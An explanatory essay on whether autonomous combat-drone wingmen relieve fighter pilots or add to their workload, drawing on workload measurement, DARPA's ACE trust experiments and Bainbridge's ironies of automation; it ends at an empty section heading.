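# Do autonomous wingmen relieve fighter pilots or add to their workload?

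## What would it mean for an autonomous wingman to relieve a fighter pilot?

An autonomous wingman is an uncrewed combat aircraft that flies with a crewed fighter and follows the fighter pilot's orders without anyone flying it by hand. The US Air Force calls its version a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA). It is a large jet-powered drone that could fight other aircraft, attack ground targets, jam enemy electronics or scout ahead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025). The Air Force plans to have at least 500 in service by 2032 and about 1,000 eventually, AVweb reported in *Air Force Plans 500 Autonomous Fighters By 2032*. The larger number dates from 2023, when an official assumed two autonomous wingmen for each of roughly 500 advanced crewed fighters, so the planners started from the case of one pilot with two wingmen.

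When an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 Avenger, a jet drone that stands in for the new wingmen in tests, the orders included tactical manoeuvres, waypoint changes, a combat air patrol (circling to guard a patch of sky) and simulated engagements, according to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026). These orders leave very different amounts of work to the software. To change a waypoint, the pilot has to work out where the drone should go, whereas ordering a patrol sets a goal and leaves the route and the steps to the software, which is task-based delegation. In both cases the pilot exercises supervisory control, which means setting goals for an automated system, watching it work and stepping in when needed.

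Advocates expect autonomous wingmen to turn the pilot into a battle manager, who assigns targets, tasks and positions to several aircraft instead of handling the details of flying and fighting. They say autonomy will free up the attention this job requires, but a fighter pilot's attention is already in heavy demand.

### What a single-seat pilot already does

The pilot of a single-seat fighter flies the aircraft while monitoring its speed, height and fuel. The pilot also runs the sensors, deciding where the radar should look and which contacts deserve attention, uses the radio, holds a place in the formation, and chooses which target to shoot, with which weapon and when. If an enemy radar or missile finds the aircraft, the pilot has to notice and then turn, jam or release decoys in time. These jobs compete with one another. For example, a pilot guiding a missile by radar wants to keep the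 target in the radar's view, but the safest response to the target's own missile may be to turn away.

The historian Peter Aleshire, quoted by Roza in *What it might be like for Air Force fighter pilots* (2022), thought the hardest part of flying an F-16 was "the bewildering onslaught of information". He listed 20 items on the display in front of the pilot, about sixteen choices on the control stick's switches, and radio calls from the other jets, the ground and the distant radar aircraft that direct fighters. From this the pilot has to build situation awareness, which means knowing what is around them, what it means and what it will do next.

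Engineers have reduced cockpit work before. The F-4 Phantom of the 1960s needed a second crew member to manage its sensors and weapons, but most F-15s, which were more advanced and came later, carried one person. In a passage that Roza cites, Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, an airpower think tank, credits better human-factors design and information processing. So machines can do at least some of a crew member's work. This is weaker evidence about wingmen, because the F-15's designers simplified the pilot's own aircraft and didn't add other aircraft for the pilot to look after.

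### Mental workload and its measures

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited attention and processing capacity that their current tasks take up. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022) surveyed the field in *Human Mental Workload* and found no definition that everyone accepts, though most compare a task's demands with the capacity of the person doing it. Workload can rise even when the tasks stay the same. For example, the same radio call takes up more of a pilot's capacity when the pilot is tired or dehydrated.

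Other researchers count the total mental work that a job takes over a period, as in the definition by Xie and Salvendy that *Dual Frequency Head Maps* quotes. By that measure, an hour of lightly supervising wingmen could take more mental work than the five minutes of hard work it replaced, even if it never took up much of the pilot's capacity at any one moment.

The most common way to measure workload is to ask people to rate it. On the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire from NASA's Ames Research Center, people rate a task they have just finished on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. With ratings $R_i$ from 0 to 100, the raw score is the average, $\frac{1}{6}\sum R_i$. The weighted score is $\sum w_i R_i$, where the weights $w_i$ add up to one and reflect how much each scale matters to the person.

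Mansikka and Virtanen (2026), in *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, collected these ratings from 20 combat-ready F/A-18 pilots after 716 simulated beyond-visual-range combat missions. The mean raw score was 43.2 and the mean weighted score was 47.0. Much of that gap comes from physical demand, which pilots rated very low (13.7 on average, in a simulator that takes little physical effort) and gave little weight. For a rough comparison, the review *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* reports mean scores across 19 articles of 25.3 for the easy version of a standard laboratory multitasking test and 62.8 for the hard version. Routine simulated air combat falls in between, though people in different studies may use the scale differently.

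NASA-TLX is weak here because the pilot fills it in after the mission, so a single score covers an hour or more in which the load may have ranged from almost nothing to almost all the pilot could handle. How hard a task feels can also mislead. *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload* (Boehm, Matzke and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a rule of thumb that feels easier than a careful calculation but produces worse answers.

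A second method measures workload by how well people do a small extra task. In the detection response task, which has an international standard for use in driving research, a light or buzzer goes off every three to five seconds and the person presses a button. As mental workload rises, people respond more slowly and miss more signals. Boehm and colleagues describe an experiment by Strayer and others that compared this task with NASA-TLX and a brain-wave measure, in a driving simulator and on real roads. All three detected changes in workload. On a sensitivity scale from 0 to 1, NASA-TLX scored .95, the detection task .76 and the brain-wave measure .33.

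The extra task gives a workload reading every few seconds. However, it can miss added work that draws on different mental resources from those used to answer the buzzer, because such work may not slow the button press. The method is mostly suited to simulators, since pilots will not be asked to answer buzzers under fire.

Eye and heart measures don't interrupt the pilot. A chest strap can record the heart continuously during the flight, and cameras can track gaze and pupil width. Researchers hope such signals can give early warning. *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2016) examined whether eye measurements could predict when a person guiding simulated aircraft would fail to hear a tone. But pupils also respond to light, and the heart also speeds up under the physical strain of a hard turn. Heart measures also share part of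 the weakness of questionnaires, because the studies covered in *Detecting and Predicting Pilot Mental Workload Using Heart Rate Variability* most often used a questionnaire, usually NASA-TLX, to establish the "true" workload.

Task models estimate workload without testing a pilot. An analyst breaks a mission into small steps, scores how much each step occupies the eyes, ears, mind and hands, and adds up the scores wherever steps overlap. The method is attractive for this subject because it works for aircraft that do not exist yet, but its results depend on the list of steps. If the analyst leaves out the time a pilot spends wondering why a drone has stopped communicating, the model will underestimate the pilot's workload.

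Finally, one can measure how well the pilot does the job. Commanders care about this measure, but it can miss how hard the pilot is working. Two pilots may win the same simulated fight, one comfortably and the other with no capacity left to handle a surprise. For this reason, Longo and colleagues recommend combining self-reports, performance and bodily measures, and note that studies seldom use all three.

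### Peaks, averages and too little work

Suppose, for simplicity, that a mission's workload score is an average over time. A pilot who spends fifty minutes at 33 and ten minutes at 93 averages 43, about what the F/A-18 pilots reported, and so does a pilot who spends the whole hour at 43. Only the first pilot is in danger of missing something, during the ten busy minutes. An autonomous wingman that halved the workload of the quiet fifty minutes would lower that pilot's average to about 29 without reducing the danger.

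Boehm and colleagues tested how quickly workload changes. Their participants managed three, five or seven simulated drones whose fuel kept running down. They held the mouse cursor over a drone to read its fuel level, clicked to refuel it, and pressed a foot pedal whenever a buzzer went off. With more drones to manage, they responded to the buzzer more slowly or missed it. Recent events in the task, above all how well the person had kept track of the fuel levels, also helped predict the response to the next buzz. The researchers concluded that workload varies rapidly with recent events. The task is very different from air combat, and the predictions were far from perfect, but there is little reason to think that a fighter pilot's workload is steadier.

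Too little work is also a problem. Psychologists commonly describe the relationship between workload and performance as an upside-down U, with people performing best at a moderate workload, as *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* explains. People with too much work make errors and can lose situation awareness. Those with too little get bored, and their attention drifts from the task to their own thoughts, which *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* gives as one explanation for lapses on long watches. Some theorists also argue that people's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands little, so a pilot may have less attention available for a hard minute that follows an easy half hour. The best workload depends on the person, and skilled people tend to perform best at a higher level of difficulty.

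Relief therefore has to mean more than a lower workload score. A wingman helps if it reduces the pilot's work at the busiest moments. One that removes work during cruise but requires three decisions in the middle of a missile attack may do harm, even if the pilot's average workload falls.

### Relief compared with what?

Claims about workload compare two situations, and people who argue about autonomous wingmen often have different ones in mind.

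The first comparison is with the same pilot flying alone. A lone pilot has nobody to command, so every order to an autonomous wingman, every glance at its status and every correction is new work. The wingman also takes over some tasks, such as scouting ahead or jamming a radar, so the total workload could rise or fall. But few of the pilot's own tasks listed above go away, because the pilot still has to fly and defend the crewed jet. This is the comparison in which advocates have the hardest time showing that wingmen relieve the pilot. It is also somewhat artificial, since fighters normally fly in pairs or fours.

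The flight lead, the pilot who commands the formation, already supervises other aircraft, and an autonomous wingman would replace a human one. Human wingmen also take up the lead's attention, because they talk on the radio, need instructions and make mistakes. But a trained human can see that the lead is busy and hold a minor question for later. Boehm and colleagues point out that automation lacks this awareness and may interrupt with something trivial at the worst moment. Experiments would need to test whether a drone takes up more or less of the lead's attention than a human wingman does, and the answer probably differs between a quiet patrol and a fight.

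The third comparison is with a pilot whose drones need closer control. In a recent test, an F-22 pilot gave broad instructions to a YFQ-44A, one of the Air Force's two new designs, and the drone's software turned them into manoeuvres, Airforce Technology reported. Steering the aircraft from point to point would almost certainly have been more work for the pilot. The claim that autonomy reduces workload is safest when the comparison is with closer control, unless the pilot does not trust the software and checks each step anyway.

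All three answers can be true at once. An autonomous wingman may be much less work than a remotely steered drone, about as much as a human wingman, and more than flying without one. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Air Force wants these aircraft to expand its fighter fleet and protect its pilots at a lower cost. A pilot who works harder but brings two more jets to the fight could serve that purpose well, until the extra work causes mistakes.

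At a trade show in September 2022, Roza, a reporter, sat in a mock cockpit built by the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, with six autonomous wingmen under the call sign Minion. The mission was to jam the enemy and destroy a surface-to-air missile. Minion 2 flew in to do the jamming, but its sensor failed. Britt Hurst, a former F-15 pilot who works for Collins, used the touchscreen to send it into a holding pattern and gave the job to Minion 4. Then Minion 5's weapons failed, the enemy shot down Minions 3 and 4, a cyberattack disabled the crewed jet's weapons, and the mission was lost.

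Nobody measured workload, and the company staged the scene to demonstrate its software, which estimates the odds of success and proposes a solution. We can still compare the tasks the pilot avoided with those the pilot took on. The pilot did not have to fly the demanding and dangerous jamming run, but did have to notice that the jamming had stopped, work out why, park the faulty drone, remember which of the others carried a jammer and send one of them. This is exception handling, the work of noticing, understanding and correcting a case that the automation cannot deal with. The software's proposals may shorten this work, though Hurst himself said of them that "you're always going to have to mentally back up what that is".

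A pilot steering all six drones by waypoint could hardly have coped. A flight lead with human wingmen would probably have heard about the dead jammer in one short radio call, perhaps with an offer from someone else to take over. Compared with a pilot flying alone, the pilot in the mock cockpit had handed off one task and taken on half a dozen smaller ones, which came close together while the missile site was still working and the pilot still had to fly the crewed jet.

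## Why do advocates expect pilots to become battle managers, and what did DARPA measure?

The expectation that pilots will become battle managers draws heavily on a division of labour that DARPA, the US military's research agency, proposed for its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. According to *ACE*, DARPA's summary of the programme, a human may plan the strategy of an engagement, choose and rank the targets and pick the weapon, while software does the lower-level work of manoeuvring the aircraft and handling the tactics of each engagement. The pilot goes from operating a single aircraft to being a "mission commander", or battle manager.

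Written out, the argument that this relieves the pilot has four premises:

1. Manoeuvring the jet takes up much of a fighter pilot's attention.
2. Software can do the manoeuvring.
3. The pilot will trust the software enough to stop watching it closely.
4. Other aircraft can fight on short orders, so commanding them takes little attention.

If all four premises hold, the pilot swaps a demanding job for a lighter one. DARPA's hierarchy depends on the premises about manoeuvre, software and trust. Advocates of autonomous wingmen add the premise about short orders, pointing out that a flight lead already commands three human wingmen with such orders.

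Manoeuvring takes attention in a dogfight, a close-range turning fight between jets, which DARPA chose as the test problem for ACE. Pilots also seem to welcome help at such moments. *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022), by a former manager of ACE, describes software called Death Claw that took over the last part of aiming a jet's gun, which Javorsek classes as a difficult, high-workload task. He reports that in flight tests in 2017, performance improved substantially and the pilots' comments were unanimously positive. The software gave pilots relief at a busy moment, although their comments are weaker evidence than workload scores.

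At longer ranges, pilots give more of their attention to sensors, targets and weapons, and DARPA's hierarchy leaves most decisions about these to the human. The cockpit clutter that Aleshire described in the F-16 has little to do with manoeuvring. Software that manoeuvres the aircraft would therefore help most in a dogfight and probably much less beyond visual range.

The evidence that software can manoeuvre is stronger. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight trials, eight teams entered dogfighting programs, and the winning program beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course by five fights to none in a simulator. Rafael Ichaso, a Spanish fighter pilot, cautions in the Joint Air Power Competence Centre's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the program received exact data about its opponent, which a real aircraft would have to infer from imperfect sensors. He adds that it ran on a rack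 of computers and servers that no fighter could carry at the time.

ACE later moved to a real jet, the VISTA, an F-16 modified for flight research. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the software flew the jet while a pilot sat in the cockpit for safety. Officials called the results impressive but would not give the win–loss record, citing national security. The public therefore knows that software can fly a fighter through combat manoeuvres, but not how well it fights.

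### Flying the pilot's jet and commanding other jets

DARPA imagines a pilot attending to the wider battle while "their aircraft and teamed unmanned systems" carry out individual tactics. This vision combines software that flies the pilot's own jet with software that flies other aircraft needing only occasional orders. Advocates often cite progress on either one as a reason to expect a lighter workload, but the two affect the pilot differently.

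A rough formula makes the difference clearer. Let $f$ be the share of the pilot's attention that manoeuvring by hand takes, $m$ the share that watching the software takes when it flies instead, and $c$ the share that each of $n$ wingmen takes. If software flies the pilot's own jet, the pilot's workload changes by

$$nc - (f - m).$$

Suppose manoeuvring takes 40 per cent of the pilot's attention and each of two wingmen takes 10. If watching the software takes 10 per cent, workload falls by 10 points. If watching it takes 30, workload rises by 10 points, even though the software flies exactly as well. And if the pilot still flies by hand, the term in brackets disappears and workload rises by 20 points, less whatever jobs the wingmen take off the pilot's hands. (The numbers are invented, and attention doesn't add up this neatly, because listening interferes less with looking than a second visual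 task does.)

The autonomous wingmen that the US Air Force plans to buy do not fly the pilot's own jet, so a successful dogfight by VISTA provides almost no information about $c$. That makes it weak evidence that the wingmen will relieve pilots. Penney (2022), in *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations*, made a similar criticism of the research of the time. She thought AlphaDogfight was an important step towards trust but "totally independent of any teaming behaviors". She also thought that ACE and the Air Force's own projects had concentrated on getting software to fly and neglected how it would work with people.

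### Leading human wingmen

Advocates expect each autonomous wingman to take little of a pilot's attention mainly because human wingmen already need few spoken instructions. Jason Clark, a retired Air Force officer at the defence company Raytheon, told The War Zone in 2022 that his team wanted a pilot to give tasks to autonomous wingmen the way the leader of four jets directs the other three. His colleague Steve Fino, a former F-15 pilot, said that in their programme a single pilot had been "essentially controlling four UAVs in a combat-relevant mission". The UAVs were Firebees, jet-powered target drones that the US military has used since the Cold War.

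Fino did not measure how much work this took for the pilot. The word "essentially" is also vague, since controlling four drones could mean approving four pre-planned routes or redirecting four aircraft under fire. Clark's stated goal was for talking to the drones to take the same effort as talking to human wingmen does now. If Raytheon fully achieved this, a flight lead who replaced three human wingmen with three autonomous ones would have no less work, and one who gained extra aircraft would have more.

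The Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board made a similarly modest claim in a 2022 study that Penney quotes. It said that the uncrewed aircraft will need to carry out high-level direction on their own if the pilot's workload is to be acceptable. On this view, autonomy limits the added work, but the board did not predict that pilots would have less to do than before.

Penney, who supports autonomous wingmen, gives the most detailed account of how pilots might lead them. She describes a scale of control that flight leads already use, from directive to descriptive. In directive control, the lead says exactly what to do. For example, a lead who sees an inexperienced wingman fly too far into an enemy's missile range orders "abort", and the wingman makes a maximum-G turn away. In descriptive control, which is close to task-based delegation, the lead states an aim and leaves the rest to the wingman.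 A lead busy with one fight may clear a trusted wingman to investigate a possible new threat alone, within the plan they briefed on the ground.

Directive control takes much more of the lead's attention than descriptive control. Under directive control, the lead has to watch the wingman's actions, imagine what the wingman can see, and more or less fly the mission for both of them. Leads have to do this with new wingmen. They use descriptive control with wingmen they trust, and when they are short of attention themselves. So the comparison with human wingmen supports the claim of relief only if autonomous wingmen resemble experienced human ones.

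It's not clear that autonomous wingmen would work as well with a pilot as good human ones do. A good human wingman shares the lead's picture of the fight, suggests better plans, and can answer "unable" and give the reason in a few words. Penney wants designers to build these habits into the software, and some of them look achievable. But she also warns that machine learning can fail badly in situations unlike its training, and that software cannot describe its thinking as a person can. An autonomous wingman might then perform as well as an experienced pilot on a routine patrol but poorly in a situation nobody anticipated.

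Penney recognizes that software may need close direction in unexpected and confusing situations, which is also when the pilot most needs to hand work off. She proposes letting pilots move freely along the scale during a mission. This is sensible, but it doesn't remove the problem, because moving towards directive control during a surprise still requires attention that the pilot may not have.

She devotes a chapter to overload. Pilots won't find autonomous wingmen useful, she argues, if managing them interferes with the pilot's main duties enough to endanger the mission. A pilot who distrusts a wingman may make this worse by micromanaging it, which adds unnecessary tasks and cancels the advantage of autonomy. In the formula, $c$ therefore depends on the pilot's trust as well as the quality of the software.

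Workload also depends heavily on how the pilot gives orders. Penney recounts that engineers developing the Sidewinder, a heat-seeking missile, planned to show on a voltmeter whether the missile had a good lock on its target. Test pilot Glenn Tierney objected that pilots would have to take their eyes off the enemy to read it, and the engineers found a way to use an audible tone instead. For the same reason, Penney opposes strapping a generic tablet into the cockpit to command wingmen and wants the controls built into the jet's displays and switches. Raytheon's pilots did use a tablet. Fino conceded that this was less than ideal, because pilots don't want another thing to look at, but it was quicker than rewriting the aircraft's software.

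Voice commands would leave the pilot's eyes free. Fino thought voice control would be fairly easy because pilots use a small vocabulary defined in a tactics manual, though he granted that an excited pilot may not stick to it. Penney was more doubtful, according to C4ISRNET. She wondered how voice control would work in battle and with several drones at once, and she expected pilots to need more than one control method.

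*Designing HMI for Mission Assessment of Human-Machine Teaming* (Dideriksen, Avakian and Schnell, 2022) describes a project that transcribed pilots' and controllers' speech to assess their performance. It reports speech recognition accuracy of 90 per cent on clean audio and 72 per cent with an oxygen mask and noisy radio. Speech recognition has improved since then, and a fixed list of commands is easier to recognise than free speech. Still, a pilot who had to repeat even one order in ten would notice the extra work in a fight.

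Another way to protect the pilot is to have someone else manage the wingmen. Penney distinguishes wingmen that serve one particular fighter from "untethered" ones, which an air battle manager could direct for the benefit of everyone in the area. That manager might sit in a distant radar aircraft and would not have to fly a jet. The drawback for fighter pilots is that the manager may refuse their requests for support when others need the drones more. Penney opposed having a second operator share control of a fighter's own wingmen, because the two might give contradictory orders. An untethered fleet could relieve fighter pilots more reliably than any improvement in software, but only because they would no longer be the battle managers.

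Not all pilots find the battle-manager idea convincing, even with good software. In the Joint Air Power Competence Centre's article, Ichaso expected pilots who fly alongside AI-piloted wingmen to have dramatically higher workloads, which he thought AI would have to help manage. But he found it hard to imagine someone directing an air battle as a passenger while software manoeuvred the aircraft into firing position. He could more easily picture a pilot who still flies, with timely warnings and suggestions from the software. He gave no data for this, and experience of flying by hand may make the alternative seem stranger than it is. Experiments can test whether a person can concentrate on other work while software manoeuvres their aircraft sharply.

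A writer in the Royal Australian Air Force's *The Future Combat Pilot* expects the battle manager's job to suit people like today's senior pilots, who have the knowledge to control a broader battle, and concludes that junior pilots' training will have to change. If that is right, an autonomous wingman may reduce a veteran's workload but overload a newcomer, and a test with only veterans would not show this.

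### How ACE set out to measure trust

Software that flies the jet frees the pilot's attention only if the pilot stops watching it. ACE's organisers recognised this and made trust a research subject. They hoped trust would let pilots do several things at once with confidence, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*. DARPA contracted SoarTech, an American AI company, which worked with Collins Aerospace and the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory.

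Developers of self-driving cars measure trust by the number of miles a car covers before the human takes over. Javorsek said the Air Force could not simply copy this method for air combat because it had only one suitable test aircraft, with two more to come from ACE. Car companies had thousands of vehicles collecting miles, and he cited an estimate that a self-driving car needs 275 million miles to prove itself as trustworthy as a human driver. He thought the Air Force was in effect skipping the long stage in which people supervise a system in everyday use, though he saw signs of change.

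The ACE researchers needed a measure of trust that works with far fewer hours. Javorsek outlined a method that divides the pilot's attention between a mission commander's task and a partly automated dogfight, and tracks the pilot's eyes from the helmet. A pilot who trusts the software should look at it less and get more of the commander's task done.

More trust is not always better, however. The goal was calibrated trust, which means reliance on a system that matches how reliable it is. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a presentation from SoarTech, adopted a definition by the researchers Okamura and Yamada that uses three probabilities. $P_{\text{auto}}$ is the chance that the software succeeds at a task, $P_{\text{trust}}$ is the pilot's estimate of that chance, and $P_{\text{man}}$ is the chance that the pilot would succeed by hand. Then

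$$\text{over-trust: } P_{\text{trust}} > P_{\text{man}} > P_{\text{auto}}, \qquad \text{under-trust: } P_{\text{trust}} < P_{\text{man}} < P_{\text{auto}}.$$

Suppose a pilot would win 60 per cent of fights from a certain position. If the software would win 80 per cent but the pilot believes it would win only 50, the pilot under-trusts it and will take over when the software would do better. If the software would win only 40 per cent but the pilot believes it would win 80, the pilot over-trusts it.

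The definition covers only mistakes about whether the pilot or the software should fly. It ignores a pilot who thinks the software is 95 per cent reliable when it is 80 per cent reliable, since leaving the software in charge is still the right choice. This omission matters for workload because the same pilot may go longer than is safe without checking the software.

Taylor's team tried to correct pilots' trust through the display. Their virtual-reality cockpit showed whether the jet was on the offensive, neutral or on the defensive, its estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and warnings of upcoming hard turns. Pilots found the offensive, neutral or defensive status useful, though some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to compute, and the estimate is useful only if it is reliable. The turn warning was not fully working during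 the evaluation.

The team also had to slow the display to a speed that people can follow, because the software reassessed the fight several times a second. They noted that a poor display could reduce a pilot's trust even when the software flew well. These were early findings in virtual reality, and Taylor gave no workload scores.

### The University of Iowa flights

The Iowa laboratory studied the question in flight with the L-29, a two-seat jet trainer with cockpit sensors that record the pilot's bodily responses. According to *Automating Flight Control*, the software calculated the control inputs and a safety pilot carried them out. Participants therefore experienced real turns and G-forces, which a desktop simulator can't reproduce, while doing other work. However, they may have trusted the aircraft partly because a human was at the controls throughout.

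In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (2022), Highland, Schnell and colleagues ran an experiment with nine pilots and nine live-flight scenarios. The pilots did a mission manager's task while monitoring an autonomous agent flying their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded the pilots' eye movements, real-time mental workload, and performance on the task. From these they derived three possible signs of trust: whether pilots disengaged the autonomy, how much they looked across to check on it, and how hard they were working. They validated these signs against the pilots' own ratings of trust.

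It was a first attempt, and the three signs are ambiguous. A pilot who seldom checks the software may trust it, with or without good reason, or may be too busy with the other task to look. Highland and colleagues acknowledged that their measure could not yet distinguish appropriate trust from over-trust or under-trust. The participants were also evaluation pilots from the Air Force's Test Pilot School, whose job is to assess unfamiliar aircraft. Penney argues that autonomous wingmen must be shown to work with average pilots of varying experience, and any estimate of the effort needed to monitor them must be tested with such pilots too.

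Monitoring may also be harder at some points in a fight than at others. In *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, a master's thesis supervised by Schnell, Thompson (2022) set out to find which phases of air combat manoeuvring raise or lower the workload of a pilot whose jet an autonomous agent is flying. He considered the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions, the number of cockpit tasks and the information on display, among other factors. The study rests on the idea that pilots can take on battle tasks only when their workload leaves room for them. If workload peaks just as the two jets close on each other, the pilot would have no spare capacity when a wingman is most likely to need an order, even if the software flies well.

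Dideriksen and colleagues describe a related project in which an AI agent flew the pilot's L-29 while the pilot directed up to four simulated drone wingmen against incoming cruise missiles. Naval officers acting as controllers told the pilot about threats. This set-up comes closest to DARPA's full vision, because software flew both the pilot's jet and the drones. The researchers estimated workload from the heart's electrical activity on a scale of 1 to 10. They treated 4 to 6 as the best range, with too little work below it and too much above.

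The researchers aimed to design displays for instructors and commanders, so the study doesn't settle whether the pilots were better off than they would have been flying by hand. The scoring also shows how easily a low workload can be treated as a success. Their "workload efficiency" measure adds 4 to a pilot's performance score and subtracts the workload. A pilot whose workload is 2 therefore gains two points, even though the researchers class a 2 as too little work. Heart readings are a doubtful gauge of mental effort in a jet that is turning hard.

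### What happened when pilots had help with monitoring

The most direct evidence on how much monitoring demands of pilots comes from Smith and Schnell (2026), *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, which DARPA partly funded through ACE. During live air combat manoeuvres, autonomous agents controlled the aircraft for the purposes of the experiment, while pilots worked on non-flying tasks related to the fight. The pilots did this with and without an attention calibration system, meant to help them divide their attention between watching the autonomy and doing the other tasks. The researchers measured where the pilots looked, how they held their heads, their workload, their trust and their performance on the tasks.

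With the attention system on, task performance and trust rose and workload fell. Smith and Schnell's abstract gives the direction of these changes but not their size or the number of pilots, so the benefit could be anything from slight to large. Software was supposedly flying the jet in both conditions, so the gain came from the attention system. The experiment does not show that pilots work less hard when software flies than when they fly themselves. In the formula above, it shows that help with monitoring can reduce $m$, but it does not measure $f$.

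If helping pilots divide their attention improved their work and lowered their workload, then they had been dividing it less well on their own, and had probably spent some effort deciding when to check the software. An advocate who counts all the attention once spent on flying as free is therefore overestimating, because some of it goes into watching the software, even when the software never makes a mistake. A pilot who hardly watches avoids that effort for a while but risks taking over slowly and badly later, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

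There are other possible explanations. The attention system may have given pilots information that made the fight easier to follow, and pilots may have worked harder with a new device. We also cannot assume that the increase in trust was good. If the agents flew reliably, more trust brought pilots closer to calibrated trust. But a system that raises trust in good and bad software alike would be dangerous, and Taylor pointed out that calibrating trust sometimes means telling a pilot to trust the software less. A convincing test would include an agent that sometimes flies badly and check whether pilots' trust falls when it should.

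Simulator research offers some support for the general idea. *Fighter Cockpit Adaption to Online Situation Awareness* used eye tracking to estimate which information a pilot had missed, and triggered an alert when the pilot had missed too much. The alerts improved pilots' performance when something important changed unpredictably. The researchers warned that eye tracking is harder in a real cockpit. The Iowa flights suggest that it can be done, at least in a trainer with a research team's support.

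It is uncertain how far these results apply to autonomous wingmen. A pilot whose own jet is flying itself can feel each turn and look outside to see whether the manoeuvre makes sense. A wingman many miles away could be harder to monitor, because it appears as a symbol on a screen and the pilot learns about its mistakes only through the data it sends or by noticing that it isn't where it should be. But a wingman's bad turn does not immediately threaten the pilot's life, so the pilot may be willing to check it less often. ACE's trust experiments did not compare monitoring a wingman with monitoring one's own jet.

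The Iowa laboratory has since helped to test command of separate aircraft. The War Zone reported that in one series of flights with Lockheed Martin, a human "battle manager" aboard an L-39 jet trainer used a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-controlled L-29s, which worked together to defeat two mock enemies. The Operator Performance Laboratory (2026) describes a demonstration in which two stand-ins for autonomous wingmen were commanded from a tablet aboard another aircraft. The wingmen flew a patrol, engaged virtual threats and returned to base under autonomous control. Lockheed Martin concludes in its summary that such systems "can cut pilot workload", but it gives no figure or baseline for comparison. The L-39 has two seats, so the battle manager may not have been flying it, whereas the pilot of an F-22 or F-35 has to fly and command the wingmen.

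## Why does research on automation predict new work for the person supervising it?

Smith and Schnell's pilots needed help checking on the software that was flying the jet, a job that existed only because of the software. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described this kind of work decades earlier. She focused mainly on process industries, such as power generation, where computers ran the process and people sat in the control room in case something went wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that automation could enlarge the problems with human operators that engineers hoped it would remove.

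### Bainbridge's argument

The argument starts with a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable and inefficient. The designer automates whatever they know how to automate and leaves the rest to the operator. These remaining tasks may not fit together as a job, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting the person who does them. The operator also takes on the new duty of watching the automation and either taking over or calling for help if it goes wrong.

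Taking over from automation requires skills that people lose when they only watch it. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge pointed out that an expert who has been monitoring an automated process may handle the controls like a beginner. The extra corrections add to the operator's workload when something has probably already gone wrong. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge also mentioned a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills gained by running plants by hand, which later generations would not have.

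Operators also lose track of the current situation, which can happen even when their skills are intact. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from automation in a hurry can't do this and must decide with very little information.

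Engineers install a computer because it decides faster than a person and considers more factors, so the person supervising it can't check each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. For the person to follow the details, the computer would have to decide at human speed and by methods people understand, even if other methods work better. Taylor's team faced a mild form of this problem when it had to slow its cockpit display.

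Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a valve slowly clogs, the controller keeps opening it further to maintain normal flow, so the operator sees nothing wrong until the valve can't open any more. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

Lisanne Bainbridge concluded in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. For an autonomous wingman, the easy parts are probably keeping formation, following a route and circling a point. The pilot would still have to handle an ambiguous radar contact, a broken jammer or a change of plan.

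Bainbridge acknowledged that automation can help. She reported a study by Ephrath and Young in which people controlled a single thing better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. She took this to suggest that aids are most useful at higher workloads, which supports the advocates of autonomous wingmen. But she also cited a study by Ephrath in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. One plausible reason for the difference is that pilots can leave an autopilot alone, whereas an aid saves no effort if the operator works out every answer again.

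### The effort of keeping watch

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008), in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, concluded that vigilance tasks, in which people watch for rare signals over a long period, demand a lot of effort. They reviewed studies of different types of task, reported workload, brain activity and stress. People found the work hard. They also became less engaged and more distressed, and these changes were larger when the task was more difficult. Researchers had long thought that vigilance tasks demanded little effort, and that people got worse at them because too little stimulation made them less alert.

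Systematic research on how well people keep watch began with radar operators in the Second World War. Performance typically starts to decline after 20 to 30 minutes, and under some conditions after only five. Grier and colleagues (2003) favour the explanation that watchers run short of processing capacity. Helton and Russell (2015) describe a continuing dispute between this overload theory and the older theory that watchers get bored, with some researchers looking for a compromise. Which theory is right matters for cockpit design, because an extra task should help a bored pilot but make matters worse for one who is short of capacity.

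The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* says that armoured vehicle crews spend much of their time monitoring for signs that they must suddenly act, and that people are not well suited to this task, particularly when they are short of sleep. A pilot on a long, uneventful patrol with two autonomous wingmen would have much the same job, though a pilot in a fight would not, because a great deal is happening. The vigilance findings therefore apply mainly to the quiet parts of a mission, and show that watching reliable wingmen would take effort even then.

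### Why busy people miss failures

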